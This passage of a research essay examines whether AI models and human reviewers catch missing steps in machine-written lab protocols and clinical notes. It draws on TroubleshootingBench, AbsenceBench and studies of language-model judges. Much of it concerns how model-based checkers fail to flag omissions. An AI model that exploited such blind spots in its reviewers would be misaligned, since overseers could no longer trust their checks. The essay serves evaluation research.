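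OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 protocols, and the model must work out what went wrong or how to correct it. The protocols are unpublished, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers. OpenAI compared models with the 80th percentile of human experts, a score of 36.4%. Its two gpt-oss models from 2025 scored lower, but they are too old and too small to represent current systems. OpenAI was still using the test in 2026. Its *GPT-5.5*, the safety report for a later model, lists the test alongside a separate evaluation named "Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting", as does *GPT-5.5 Instant*.

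About four in five experts scored 36.4% or less on questions that other experts had written about their own methods. One explanation is that much bench knowledge is local, so a well-trained scientist from another laboratory doesn't have it. Another is that the questions have several reasonable answers and the marking scheme accepts only some of them. Dim colour on an ELISA plate, for instance, could come from dried wells, an old substrate or a weak antibody, and an experienced scientist could name the wrong one. In either case, beating the experts would not show that a model knows what a particular laboratory does.

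BenchBench-Protocol, the test based on scientists' own changes to published protocols, gives models the original protocol and internet access, so they can look up details that someone has put online. In an informal analysis of the failures, Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, and worse when they needed tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. They suggest that this may explain the weaker results on troubleshooting and on adapting procedures.

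That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The rubrics come from what one scientist did. If a scientist changed an incubation because the laboratory's shaker was slow, a model could propose an equally good change and still lose credit. Expert reviewers checked that each rubric was scientifically accurate, but other choices could also be sound. Sivakumar and colleagues didn't have scientists from other laboratories attempt the tasks, so nobody knows whether an experienced outsider would have guessed the preferred answer more often than the best model.

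The scores by field are weak evidence that models fail mainly where handling matters most. Claude Opus 5 scored 58% on cell culture, the kind of work that Bissell and Crotty describe as so sensitive to small differences, and 64% on molecular biology and cloning, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The choice of grader made a larger difference. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks in place of GPT-5.6 Terra, its own average rose from 55% to 66%, and every other model's score rose too.

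Computer tests don't measure whether a person can carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with help from mid-2025 language models or with the internet alone. Of those with model help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. If the two groups were about the same size, four people completed it with model help and five without.

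A low completion rate doesn't necessarily mean that written advice can't replace experience. If a sequence has five stages and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each, only about 8% of novices would complete all five, even though they would be doing reasonably well at every stage. A novice could fail a stage because of poor pipetting, but also because of incorrect advice, a misread instruction, a question they didn't think to ask, or lack of time.

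The trial compared two sources of written help, and neither group was assigned an experienced colleague at the bench. A third group with such a colleague would have shown how much personal instruction adds, but not how much of that benefit comes from tacit knowledge, since a colleague also corrects misreadings and provides facts that a better protocol could have included. To isolate tacit knowledge, researchers would have to give every group the same full written protocol and let only one group watch an expert or practise beforehand. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old, so its results provide little evidence of how much current ones could help a novice.

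### Can models put it into words?

Some of what experts know tacitly is already written down elsewhere, so the problem may be less permanent than the term "tacit knowledge" suggests. Kit manuals, for example, warn against letting ELISA wells dry out. A technician may avoid this by habit without ever having thought about it, but a model trained on the manuals can warn the technician's students. In this respect a model could be better than the expert, because it can draw on complaints from thousands of people who made the mistake.

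A single answer may also leave out details that a model could give, since Claude Opus 5 did better on BenchBench-Protocol when only the best of its ten answers counted. But picking the best answer required the rubric, and a scientist without one would have to recognise which answer contained the right detail.

The breast-tissue case shows why listing the right detail isn't enough. A model asked to list everything that might differ between two laboratories would quite possibly include stirring speed, but it might also include enzyme batches, water, temperature, the age of the tissue and 40 other things. The two groups were experts and could have drawn up a similar list. They needed to know which item to test first, and Crotty's account suggests that their knowledge led them towards the wrong ones. A model that learned from the same literature would probably start with the same items.

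Skowronek and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry and Google, tried to avoid relying on what people have written. Their system, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, writes a protocol from a video of a researcher doing the work and explaining it aloud. It combines the speech and images with a knowledge base about protein analysis. They chose this approach because, in their experience, models that write protocols from general knowledge may invent details.

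They tested it on ten procedures, from simple pipetting to operating a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by mass. Human raters compared the results with the laboratory's established protocols and gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, accuracy, order, safety instructions and formatting. This combined score doesn't show how many steps or conditions were missing. The raters also might not have noticed a missing habit if the established protocols left it out too.

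Another part of the system monitors a researcher following an existing protocol and reports any departures. To test it, a scientist made 70 deliberate mistakes across 28 recorded experiments totaling 421 steps. The system found about three-quarters of the mistakes, but the detection rate varied greatly by type of mistake.

| Mistake by the researcher | Share the system found |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step | 91% |
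| Carried out a step incorrectly | 53% |
| Changed the order of steps | 38% |

The system scored 91% by checking a video for actions missing from it, using a reference protocol that listed every step, so the result doesn't show that models are good at finding omissions in protocols. If the reference protocol had lacked a blocking step, a researcher who followed it exactly would have passed. The test is still useful because it shows that omissions can be easier to find than errors when the checker has a list of what should be there.

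It also raised about 75 false alarms while finding about 52 real mistakes, so only 41% of its reports were right. Skowronek and colleagues consider this acceptable because a researcher can review a false alarm, whereas a missed mistake may spoil the experiment. That is reasonable if each check takes only a few seconds.

The system's failures matter more for tacit knowledge than its average score does. It sampled the video once per second and had trouble with fast actions, exact positions such as which well received a liquid, and specialised equipment that looked alike. Much physical skill consists of small, quick movements. Tapping an ELISA plate takes less than a second, so the system might record the tap but be unable to judge its force.

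The publisher of JoVE, a journal of filmed methods, argued below Crotty's article that video could easily have documented the difference that took the breast-tissue groups a year to find. Crotty doubted it, because film-makers leave out generic steps to keep videos short, and stirring is a very generic step. An automated system removes the pressure to edit, since nobody has to watch the whole recording. At one frame per second, the system couldn't measure how fast a stirrer turns, but it was good at reading text on equipment, so it might have read the speed from a display.

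It would then have to decide whether to include the number in the protocol. The researcher's spoken explanation helps show what matters, but people explain the parts they know are important. Someone who has always stirred at the same speed would probably just say they were breaking up the tissue.

Skowronek and colleagues capture judgement in another way, without requiring anyone to state a rule. Before using a mass spectrometer, a researcher has to decide whether it is performing well enough. Their system compares the latest quality measurements with earlier ones and with what experts decided at the time, recommends whether to proceed, and records what the researcher does next. Over time, these records become worked examples that can preserve an expert's judgement after the expert leaves. They would also preserve the expert's bad habits unless someone checked the decisions against how the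 runs turned out.

Skowronek and colleagues have tested the system only in the laboratory where they developed it, with instructions written for that setting. Everyone involved, including the raters, may share much of the unwritten knowledge there. A more demanding test would be to send the video-based protocols to a laboratory that had never used the methods and count how often its staff had to call with questions.

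## Do human reviewers miss what is absent?

Raters who share a laboratory's habits may not notice when a protocol leaves one of them out. A common, broader claim is that reviewers catch wrong content but miss absent content. This claim is supported mostly by argument, because few experiments have compared how often people catch each kind of error.

### The argument from absence

The argument runs as follows.

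1. An omission leaves no text for a reviewer to react to.
2. To notice the omission, a reviewer therefore has to produce the missing item from memory.
3. Experts are the people most likely to remember the item, but they fill gaps as they read and don't notice that they have done so.
4. Reviewers therefore miss omissions more often than wrong statements.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning to explain why language models overlook facts missing from clinical notes. They suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. But they don't extend this conclusion to people, because the best evidence they found on physicians suggests the opposite.

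The conclusion compares how often reviewers miss omissions with how often they miss wrong statements, so it isn't enough to show that omissions are hard to spot. Wrong statements can be hard to spot too. A reviewer who reads "pNPP" in step 7 of the ovalbumin draft has to remember, or look up, that horseradish peroxidase doesn't act on it. But the word prompts the reviewer to check, whereas nothing in the draft mentions the missing blocking step. The argument therefore depends on how much a prompt helps and how many omissions come without one.

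### What an omission leaves behind

Most of the gaps in the ovalbumin draft leave some clue.

| Missing from the draft | Clue in the text | What the reviewer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation temperature in step 5 | Temperatures in steps 3 and 7 | Almost nothing |
| Blank wells | A list in step 3 of what goes into the wells | The idea that some wells should have no sample |
| Disposal of the acid | Sulfuric acid in step 8 | The question of where it goes afterwards |
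| A warning about drying | Empty wells between steps 6 and 7 | The knowledge that a delay does damage |
| A blocking step | None | The whole step |

Only the missing blocking step fits the claim that an omission leaves nothing to react to. The other omissions do leave something, but a reviewer has to recognize an absence as a signal, and psychologists have found that people are bad at this.

People learn a rule more easily when the presence of a feature marks the right answer than when its absence does. This is called the *feature-positive effect*. Tufts University's *CONCEPTS* describes a class exercise in which students see pairs of numbers, choose the "correct" one and learn at once whether they were right. Both versions use the same pairs. The vast majority of students work out the rule within ten trials when the correct choice has the feature, but they almost certainly won't work it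 out within 20 when the correct choice lacks it.

Formal experiments also find that people have more trouble with what is absent than with what is present. McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, gave adults cards of letters, some of which had two matching letters on one side. Adults needed significantly fewer trials to learn that the match marked the correct answer than to learn that its absence did. A related difference appears in visual search, where people find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but take longer to find a plain circle with each lined circle added.

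These results support the argument only up to a point. The students had to discover a rule, whereas a reviewer who knows ELISA already knows that a plate needs blocking. The size of the missing feature may also matter. In one experiment with pigeons, the effect reversed when the distinguishing mark covered 7% of the display instead of 0.5%, and the birds learned faster from its absence. If people behave similarly, a reviewer might notice at once that a protocol has no materials list but overlook two missing wells out of 96.

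### Recalling what isn't there

The closest experiment to reviewing an incomplete document is in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which studied the diagrams engineers use to organise everything that could go wrong with a system. Its trees showed why a car might fail to start, with four to eight branches that each grouped related causes, such as problems with the fuel supply. The researchers varied what the tree included and asked people to estimate how likely the different kinds of failure were.

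Suppose one branch of a fault tree accounts for 30 of every 100 failures, and someone removes it. A reader who notices should attribute 70 failures to the remaining branches and 30 to causes the tree doesn't show. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what the trees left out. The missing causes included ordinary ones that many drivers would recognise, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain the result, and people seem to have judged each tree by the causes it showed.

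A machine-written protocol could also lead reviewers to overlook missing steps. Nine numbered steps with volumes and times look like a complete method, and a reviewer may check those nine without asking whether there should be a tenth. The risk seems greater with one-click approval panels, because the panel determines which questions come to mind.

Fischhoff and colleagues also tested the effect of detail. Splitting one branch into two made people think its causes were more important, but adding detail to the whole tree changed their perceptions only slightly. This is some evidence that a long, detailed protocol doesn't hide its gaps better than a short one. Uneven detail is a more natural worry. Three careful wash instructions might make washing seem like the main way an ELISA goes wrong, and draw attention away from blocking.

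The experiment differs from a review, though, because people estimated how often things would fail and didn't search for missing causes. A person who underestimates unlisted problems might still name several when asked directly. A protocol reviewer told to look for gaps could therefore do much better than the fault-tree results suggest, while one told to "check this" may not.

Whether people notice missing details depends a lot on their task. The team that tried to repeat published cancer experiments found gaps in every method it had to turn into a working protocol. The journals' reviewers may have missed those gaps, or seen them and thought them too minor to mention.

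### Do experts fill the gaps?

Experienced readers probably fill in many missing steps without effort. "Wash the plate and add the substrate" leaves out emptying the wells in between, which anyone who has run an ELISA would do without thinking. Experts might also fill in gaps that matter.

Research on teaching gives some indirect support. Experts tend to describe tasks more abstractly than novices do, and beginners find the experts' instructions harder to follow. Experts' knowledge makes certain details seem too obvious to include. Eymann, Lachmann and Czernochowski (2025), in *When ChatGPT Writes Your Research Proposal*, saw something similar among graduate students, who are not yet experts. They asked ten students and five instances of ChatGPT-4 to outline a psychology experiment on diet, personality and taste in music, and to list the equipment needed. Four of the five ChatGPT lists included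 statistical software, but none of the students listed any. Eymann and colleagues suggest that the students took it for granted.

That finding is about what people write. A student who forgets to list software might still notice that it is missing from another student's list, although the same assumption would make this less likely.

Two researchers, each with more than 12 years' experience of running and evaluating experiments, rated all 15 of the study's proposals without knowing that a model had written some of them. One of the ChatGPT outlines included a blood sample at the start but never used or analysed it. Another called for a blind taste test of two pizza toppings that anyone could tell apart by taste. The raters still considered the procedures logical, and gave ChatGPT a median score of 10 out of 10 for validity, compared with 7.5 for the students.

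By the definitions used here, the unused blood sample is probably an omission, since the outline lacks a step that would use it. The taste test is an error of commission. The experts' scores reflected neither problem, so the example fits a general leniency towards fluent text better than a specific tendency to miss gaps. Eymann and colleagues suspect that elaborate language and longer explanations hid the problems. However, the experts were rating their agreement with 13 general statements, and nobody had asked them to list faults, so they may have noticed both problems and decided that an otherwise good outline deserved full marks.

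Experts can also read the correct word where the text has a wrong one. Many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A technician who has used TMB with every peroxidase assay for ten years might read "substrate solution" and picture the right bottle. If experts correct wrong words as readily as they fill gaps, the habit makes them worse reviewers, but it doesn't make omissions harder to catch than wrong statements.

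Expertise can also make omissions harder to notice. Reviewers who have blocked more plates are more likely to remember the blocking step, but also more likely to assume that the author intended it even if the protocol leaves it out. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and this may depend on what reviewers are asked. An expert can truthfully answer yes to "Could you run this?" even if the protocol has five gaps. Asking "Could a new student run this without asking you anything?" encourages the expert to look for what the student wouldn't know. Comparing the answers to the two questions would be an inexpensive way to show how much experts fill in as they read.

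### Planted errors in journal papers

Medical journals have run the largest experiments on what reviewers catch. The usual method is to put known mistakes into a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many they report. Researchers use these *planted errors* because nobody knows how many mistakes an ordinary paper contains.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The team randomly assigned them to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. It planned to send every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper.

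The reviewers found few of the major errors.

| Test paper | Major errors found, average out of 9 | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| First, before training | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

Training helped reviewers briefly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors after training, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Even the better-performing trained group missed almost six errors on average. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

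None of these averages separates missing content from wrong content. A "methodological error" is a fault in the research, and it can be evident from what a paper says or leaves out. The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, where the way researchers assign patients to treatments favours one group. A reviewer could infer this from a description of a bad procedure, or suspect it because the paper doesn't describe the procedure. Sorting the planted errors into omissions and wrong statements, then comparing detection rates, would give only a rough first answer, because the nine errors also differ in importance and in how much statistical knowledge a reviewer needs to recognise them.

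Schroter and colleagues found that more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had identified the biased randomisation. Among reviewers who didn't recommend rejection, the share was below 40% for every paper, and these reviewers also found fewer errors overall. This doesn't show that finding one error leads to finding another, because careful reviewers would find more errors and reject more papers anyway. But finding a serious mistake may also make a reviewer suspicious and lead to a closer search. If so, the pNPP in the ovalbumin draft might help a reviewer find the missing blocking step.

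The nearest figure for missing content alone comes from real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in randomised trials. A reporting deficiency typically means that a paper doesn't say how the researchers did something. One fifth is lower than the 29% to 33% detection rate for planted errors, as expected if reviewers are more likely to miss what is absent.

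This is weak support, however. The two figures come from different reviewers and papers, and the planted errors were all serious or prominent enough for a research team to choose them. Reviewers also don't write down everything they notice, so a count of review comments doesn't show whether they missed an omission or chose not to mention it. For example, a reviewer who has found biased randomisation may not bother to mention that the paper doesn't name the randomisation software.

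### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The main evidence against the asymmetry also comes from medicine, but the text under review was machine-written. Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) examined whether physicians would correct mistakes in a language model's draft replies to patients' messages.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each saw 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. The physicians could edit a draft before sending it, and the researchers examined whether their edits had removed the problem.

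On average, each physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all of them. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that is the range across the four drafts, between five and seven physicians caught each problem, and the catch rates for the easiest and hardest drafts differed by only ten percentage points, whichever drafts contained the omissions.

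This is a problem for the argument from absence. If omissions were as hard to see as the argument implies, nearly all the physicians should have overlooked a missing warning, and they should have caught false statements much more easily. Fox and colleagues conclude that human reviewers miss omissions "but not selectively". They call the comparison only indicative, because they did not test people themselves and the physicians reviewed messages, while Fox and colleagues studied clinical notes.

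Four faulty drafts are too few to rule out a sizable difference. If two contained an omission and two a wrong statement, twenty physicians would give 40 reviews of each kind. If about a third of reviews succeed, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 20 percentage points in either direction. A true gap of 43% against 23%, which would be large enough to matter in a laboratory, could have gone undetected.

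Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for which physicians took part. The choice of mistakes probably matters more. A reply that doesn't tell a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care is much easier to fault than one that leaves out a minor side effect. With only two examples of each kind, replacing a single draft could create a difference or reverse it, and having more physicians read the same four drafts wouldn't fix that.

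The task may also have made omissions easier to spot than they would be in a protocol. The physicians had the patient's message, so if a patient asked two questions and the draft answered only one, they could find the gap by comparing the texts. Someone reviewing an ELISA protocol may have only a title and a stated purpose to compare it with, and that comparison wouldn't reveal a missing blocking step.

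On the other hand, the researchers counted only the problems that physicians corrected, and the physicians may have noticed more. A physician might have seen that a reply lacked some advice and decided to give it by phone or at the next appointment, whereas leaving a false statement in place is harder to justify. If physicians often put off advice this way, they noticed omissions more often than the results suggest, and the evidence against the asymmetry is stronger than it looks.

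### A test nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to measure whether people reviewing machine-written lab protocols miss omissions more often than wrong statements. The LabCompiler and BioPRM tests measured how well language models found faults, so the evidence about human reviewers comes from people reviewing journal papers, patient messages and a handful of psychology proposals.

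The experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers could make two versions of a sound protocol, one that omits a detail and one that gets it wrong. In the ovalbumin assay, one version of step 5 would give no incubation temperature, and another would give 4 °C instead of 22 °C. One version of step 3 would have no blank wells, and another would tell the executor to put food extract in them. Each reviewer would see only one version of a given protocol, and the comparison between versions would involve the same detail, with the same importance. Some protocols would be left intact, to show how often reviewers object to sound text.

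The main difficulty would be the number of reviews needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 23%, the researchers would need about 310 reviews of each kind of damage. If each reviewer read five protocols with an omission and five with a wrong statement, that would take 62 reviewers. It would take more in practice, because one person's reviews tend to resemble one another. The damaged details would also have to cover many different protocols, or the result would depend on which few happened to be chosen, as it may have with the four patient messages.

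### Why most surviving errors can be omissions anyway

Many scientists will have found that most of the mistakes they discover at the bench are things the protocol left out. This doesn't show that reviewers are worse at spotting omissions than other errors. If most of the errors in a protocol are omissions to begin with, most of those left after review will be too, even if reviewers catch every kind of error equally well.

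The ovalbumin draft has one wrong reagent and five omissions. If reviewers caught one third of each kind, which is close to the rate in the *BMJ* trial and among the physicians, an average of 0.67 wrong reagents and 3.33 omissions would remain. Omissions would make up 83% of the errors both before and after review, because reviewers would be catching both kinds at the same rate.

The table compares this with two other possibilities.

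| Wrong reagents caught | Omissions caught | Wrong reagents left | Omissions left | Omissions as a share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | 0.7 | 3.3 | 83% |
| Two thirds | One sixth | 0.3 | 4.2 | 93% |
| One third | Two thirds | 0.7 | 1.7 | 71% |

In the last row, reviewers catch omissions at twice the rate they catch wrong reagents, but most of the errors they miss are still omissions. They would have to catch 87% of the omissions to miss equal numbers of the two kinds of error.

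We can't tell from the share of omissions among surviving errors whether reviewers are especially prone to missing them. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of machine-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The auditors evidently could find missing content when they looked for it, but their totals don't show what proportion they found, so the audits don't settle the question.

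A stricter completeness standard would further raise omissions' share of the surviving errors, even if reviewers caught errors at the same rate. If a reader counted ten omissions in the ovalbumin draft instead of five, 6.7 would survive instead of 3.3, and omissions would make up 91% of the surviving errors.

The omissions that reviewers miss are still a problem for the person at the bench. If a draft has five omissions and a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each, independently of the others, the chance of catching all five is one in 243. The real chance is probably higher, since a careful reviewer who catches one omission is more likely to catch the next, but a single review will still usually miss something. Either halving the number of omissions in the draft or doubling the share that reviewers catch would reduce the number left after review from about 3.3 to 1.7 on average.

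## Do language models used as reviewers miss what is absent?

A laboratory without a second human reviewer can use a language model to check the protocol instead, often for a few cents. The evidence that reviewers catch wrong content but overlook missing content is much stronger for language models than for people, although most of it comes from outside the laboratory.

### Lines missing from a poem

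*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can list the lines missing from a document. Each model received the complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The task was deliberately simple, since a short computer program could get every answer right by comparing the two versions.

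The best of the 14 models, Gemini-2.5-flash, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had added. All three scored about 99 on added lines in poems, but on deleted lines Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2. Some of that gap may arise because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem even to someone who hadn't seen the original, while a poem with a line missing may still read well.

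Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to give weight to different positions in a text. A deleted line has no position in the edited copy, so the model has nothing to give weight to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the other two models gained 17 and 22 points. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help a human reader too.

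Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle with protocols that lack only one step. Letting models reason at length before answering improved scores by only 7.9% on average. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Reviewers that can question only what they can name

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested newer models on a related problem. They showed each model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model judged the words one at a time, and in the other it listed all the words that fitted the rule. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

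| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words | Listing the words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77 | 48 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 93 | 67 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 88 | 96 |

The models recognised words that fitted the rule more reliably than they produced the full set. This matters for review because a reviewer can see a wrongly included word and challenge it, but has to repeat the author's work to find an omitted one.

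Chen and colleagues also planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. The models caught wrongly included words six to seven times as often as omitted ones. That ratio overstates the difference because it ignores false alarms, in which models reported errors in correct keys. On the word-rule task, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate leaves 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions. The uncertainty range for the omission figure includes zero. On a harder task involving synonyms, the false-alarm rate for omissions was higher than the detection rate.

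Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap in the table because it lets a model apply the rule to each word in turn. It helped less reliably when there was no short rule to apply. When models had to write tests that accept every correct version of a computer program, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but did not help GPT-5.1.

### One fact missing from a clinical note

Checking a word list takes no expert knowledge, and there is a single right answer. Fox and colleagues studied something closer to a protocol, the notes that software writes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. In their study, a language model judge reads the transcript and the note and reports any faults.

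The researchers first needed notes with known omissions. They couldn't treat existing clinicians' notes as complete, because an audit by language models found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 notes it examined. So they had models extract the facts from each transcript and other models audit the lists. They then repaired the notes to match the lists and made copies with one error each. Of the 495 pairs of repaired notes and copies used for evaluation, 293 had a fact removed from the copy, 95 had something added to it and 107 had something altered in it.

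Facts were hard to remove completely. About a third appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed a later check.

The team tested eight simple judge designs. Each judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times with the answers combined. The table shows four of the designs, including the best and worst results for each kind of error.

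| What the judge checked | Answer | Ranking, wrong content | Ranking, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no, once | 88% | 50% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no, once | 79% | 54% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support only | Score, eight times | 94% | 58% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

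The ranking columns show how often the judge rated the faulty note below the sound version, with a tie counting as half, so 50% is chance. When the judge checked support and completeness and gave a single score, the omission lowered the score in 27% of pairs and left it unchanged in 63%.

Ranking is also easier than real review, because a real reviewer sees only one version of the note. On single notes, none of the eight designs was usable. The designs that flagged the most omissions also flagged about a third of the complete notes.

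These results come from one GPT-family model that answered without reasoning first. A Gemini model did better with the same prompt. Asked once for a score covering support and completeness, it flagged 19% to 20% of the notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of the complete ones. It still ranked wrong content far better than omissions (96% against 68%). Its provider doesn't let users switch off reasoning, so the improvement may come from the model or from the reasoning.

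Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools at Composo, and one of the other judges they tested is Composo's own. Its rankings were correct 89% of the time for wrong content and 52% for omissions, but it is instructed not to count omissions as errors, so the low figure was predictable. A greater concern is that they also designed one of the two methods they recommend, and that the physician who checked its results is the lead author. They have released the prompts and the benchmark judgements, so others can check the work.

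Fox and colleagues also cite some support from a separate study, in which judges of medical chatbot answers did little better than chance at assessing completeness. They cite a study of mental-health chatbots that points the other way, but its measure depends on how common each kind of error is.

### Remedies that made little difference

In the eight designs, telling the judge to look for omissions raised both detection and false alarms, so a flag became hardly more informative. Asking for eight answers instead of one helped even less.

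Composo's own judge allowed a cleaner test of the prompt's wording. With its instruction to ignore omissions, the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes that had an omission. Deleting the instruction lowered this to 13.1%, and adding an explicit request to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The explicit request is therefore worth including, but even with it the judge missed about three-quarters of the omissions.

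The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In one run, the prompt GEPA chose ranked omissions 5.2 percentage points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points worse on 47 consultations GEPA had never used. A laboratory that tunes a reviewing prompt on a few of its own protocols could easily mistake a worse prompt for a better one.

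Allowing the plain judge a large amount of reasoning raised its score for ranking omissions from 57% to 67%. But its score for ranking wrong content also rose, and the gap between the two widened.

### Listing the facts first

Two methods worked better, and both follow the enumerate-then-check approach. They first list what the note should contain, then check for each item.

The researchers built one of them as a pipeline. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicated facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

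The other method is a single prompt that GEPA wrote during an early run. It tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check them. At first it was useless, flagging 23.0% of notes with an omission and 21.9% of complete ones, because the test didn't allow the model the reasoning it needed to follow the instruction. Once allowed to reason, the model gave nearly every complete note 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

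| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Notes flagged when the fact survives elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost of checking one note once | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

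In the single prompt's detection rates, a note counts as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it. The single prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline, but its flags show only that something may be wrong. The pipeline costs about ten times as much and identifies what to look for, such as a missing drug allergy. Both methods miss most omissions, at rates similar to those of the physicians who edited draft messages to patients.

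The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the notes, giving the plain judge a ready-made list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its ranking of omissions from 57% to 63%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list gave 79%.

Averaging verdicts into a single score can also hide omissions. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, since one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the score. When the researchers averaged the pipeline's verdicts, they detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. When they instead flagged any missing critical fact, they detected 20.6% at the same rate. A protocol scored against a 40-item list has the same problem, because it could lack its blocking step and still score 97.5%.

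The contents of the list also matter. The team tried a cruder method that extracted about 62 facts from each transcript and flagged any note that didn't cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Its completeness standard was stricter than the one used to write the notes, so the flags were uninformative, even though the underlying score ranked omissions well.

Checking for expected facts is a poor way to find false ones. The pipeline's coverage score ranked wrong content correctly only 66% of the time, because an invented allergy doesn't remove any expected facts. The single prompt ranked it correctly 98% of the time. A laboratory using a coverage score like the pipeline's would need another checker for wrong reagents and impossible temperatures.

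Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. This fault is arguably milder, since someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs the researchers built, the remaining mention was under a different heading. A protocol could have the same fault if its materials list included "blocking buffer, 20 mL" but no step used it. A check for any mention of blocking would pass this protocol, and the executor would still skip the step.

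One objection to the results is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers made the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. The crude recipe partly addresses this, because it used different prompts and ranked omissions about as well as the pipeline, but it came from the same team.

Results on real notes are harder to interpret. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found no omissions. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes lacked more facts than the test notes, so some of the flags on notes that had passed the audit may have been correct. Lowering the single prompt's threshold reduced its rates to 32.2% and 5.2%. A laboratory would likewise have to set its own threshold, using protocols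 it already knew to be sound.

### What an unflagged note is worth

A reviewer who receives no flag will want to know how likely the note is to be complete. This depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f*, and the share of notes that had an omission before the check, *p*. The chance that an unflagged note still has an omission is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

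If 500 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the pipeline flags 123 of those and about 14 of the complete notes. Of the roughly 863 notes without a flag, 377 have an omission, so the chance that an unflagged note has one is 44%, compared with 50% before the check. The table gives the same calculation for other omission rates and includes, for comparison, the plain judge that scored support and completeness eight times.

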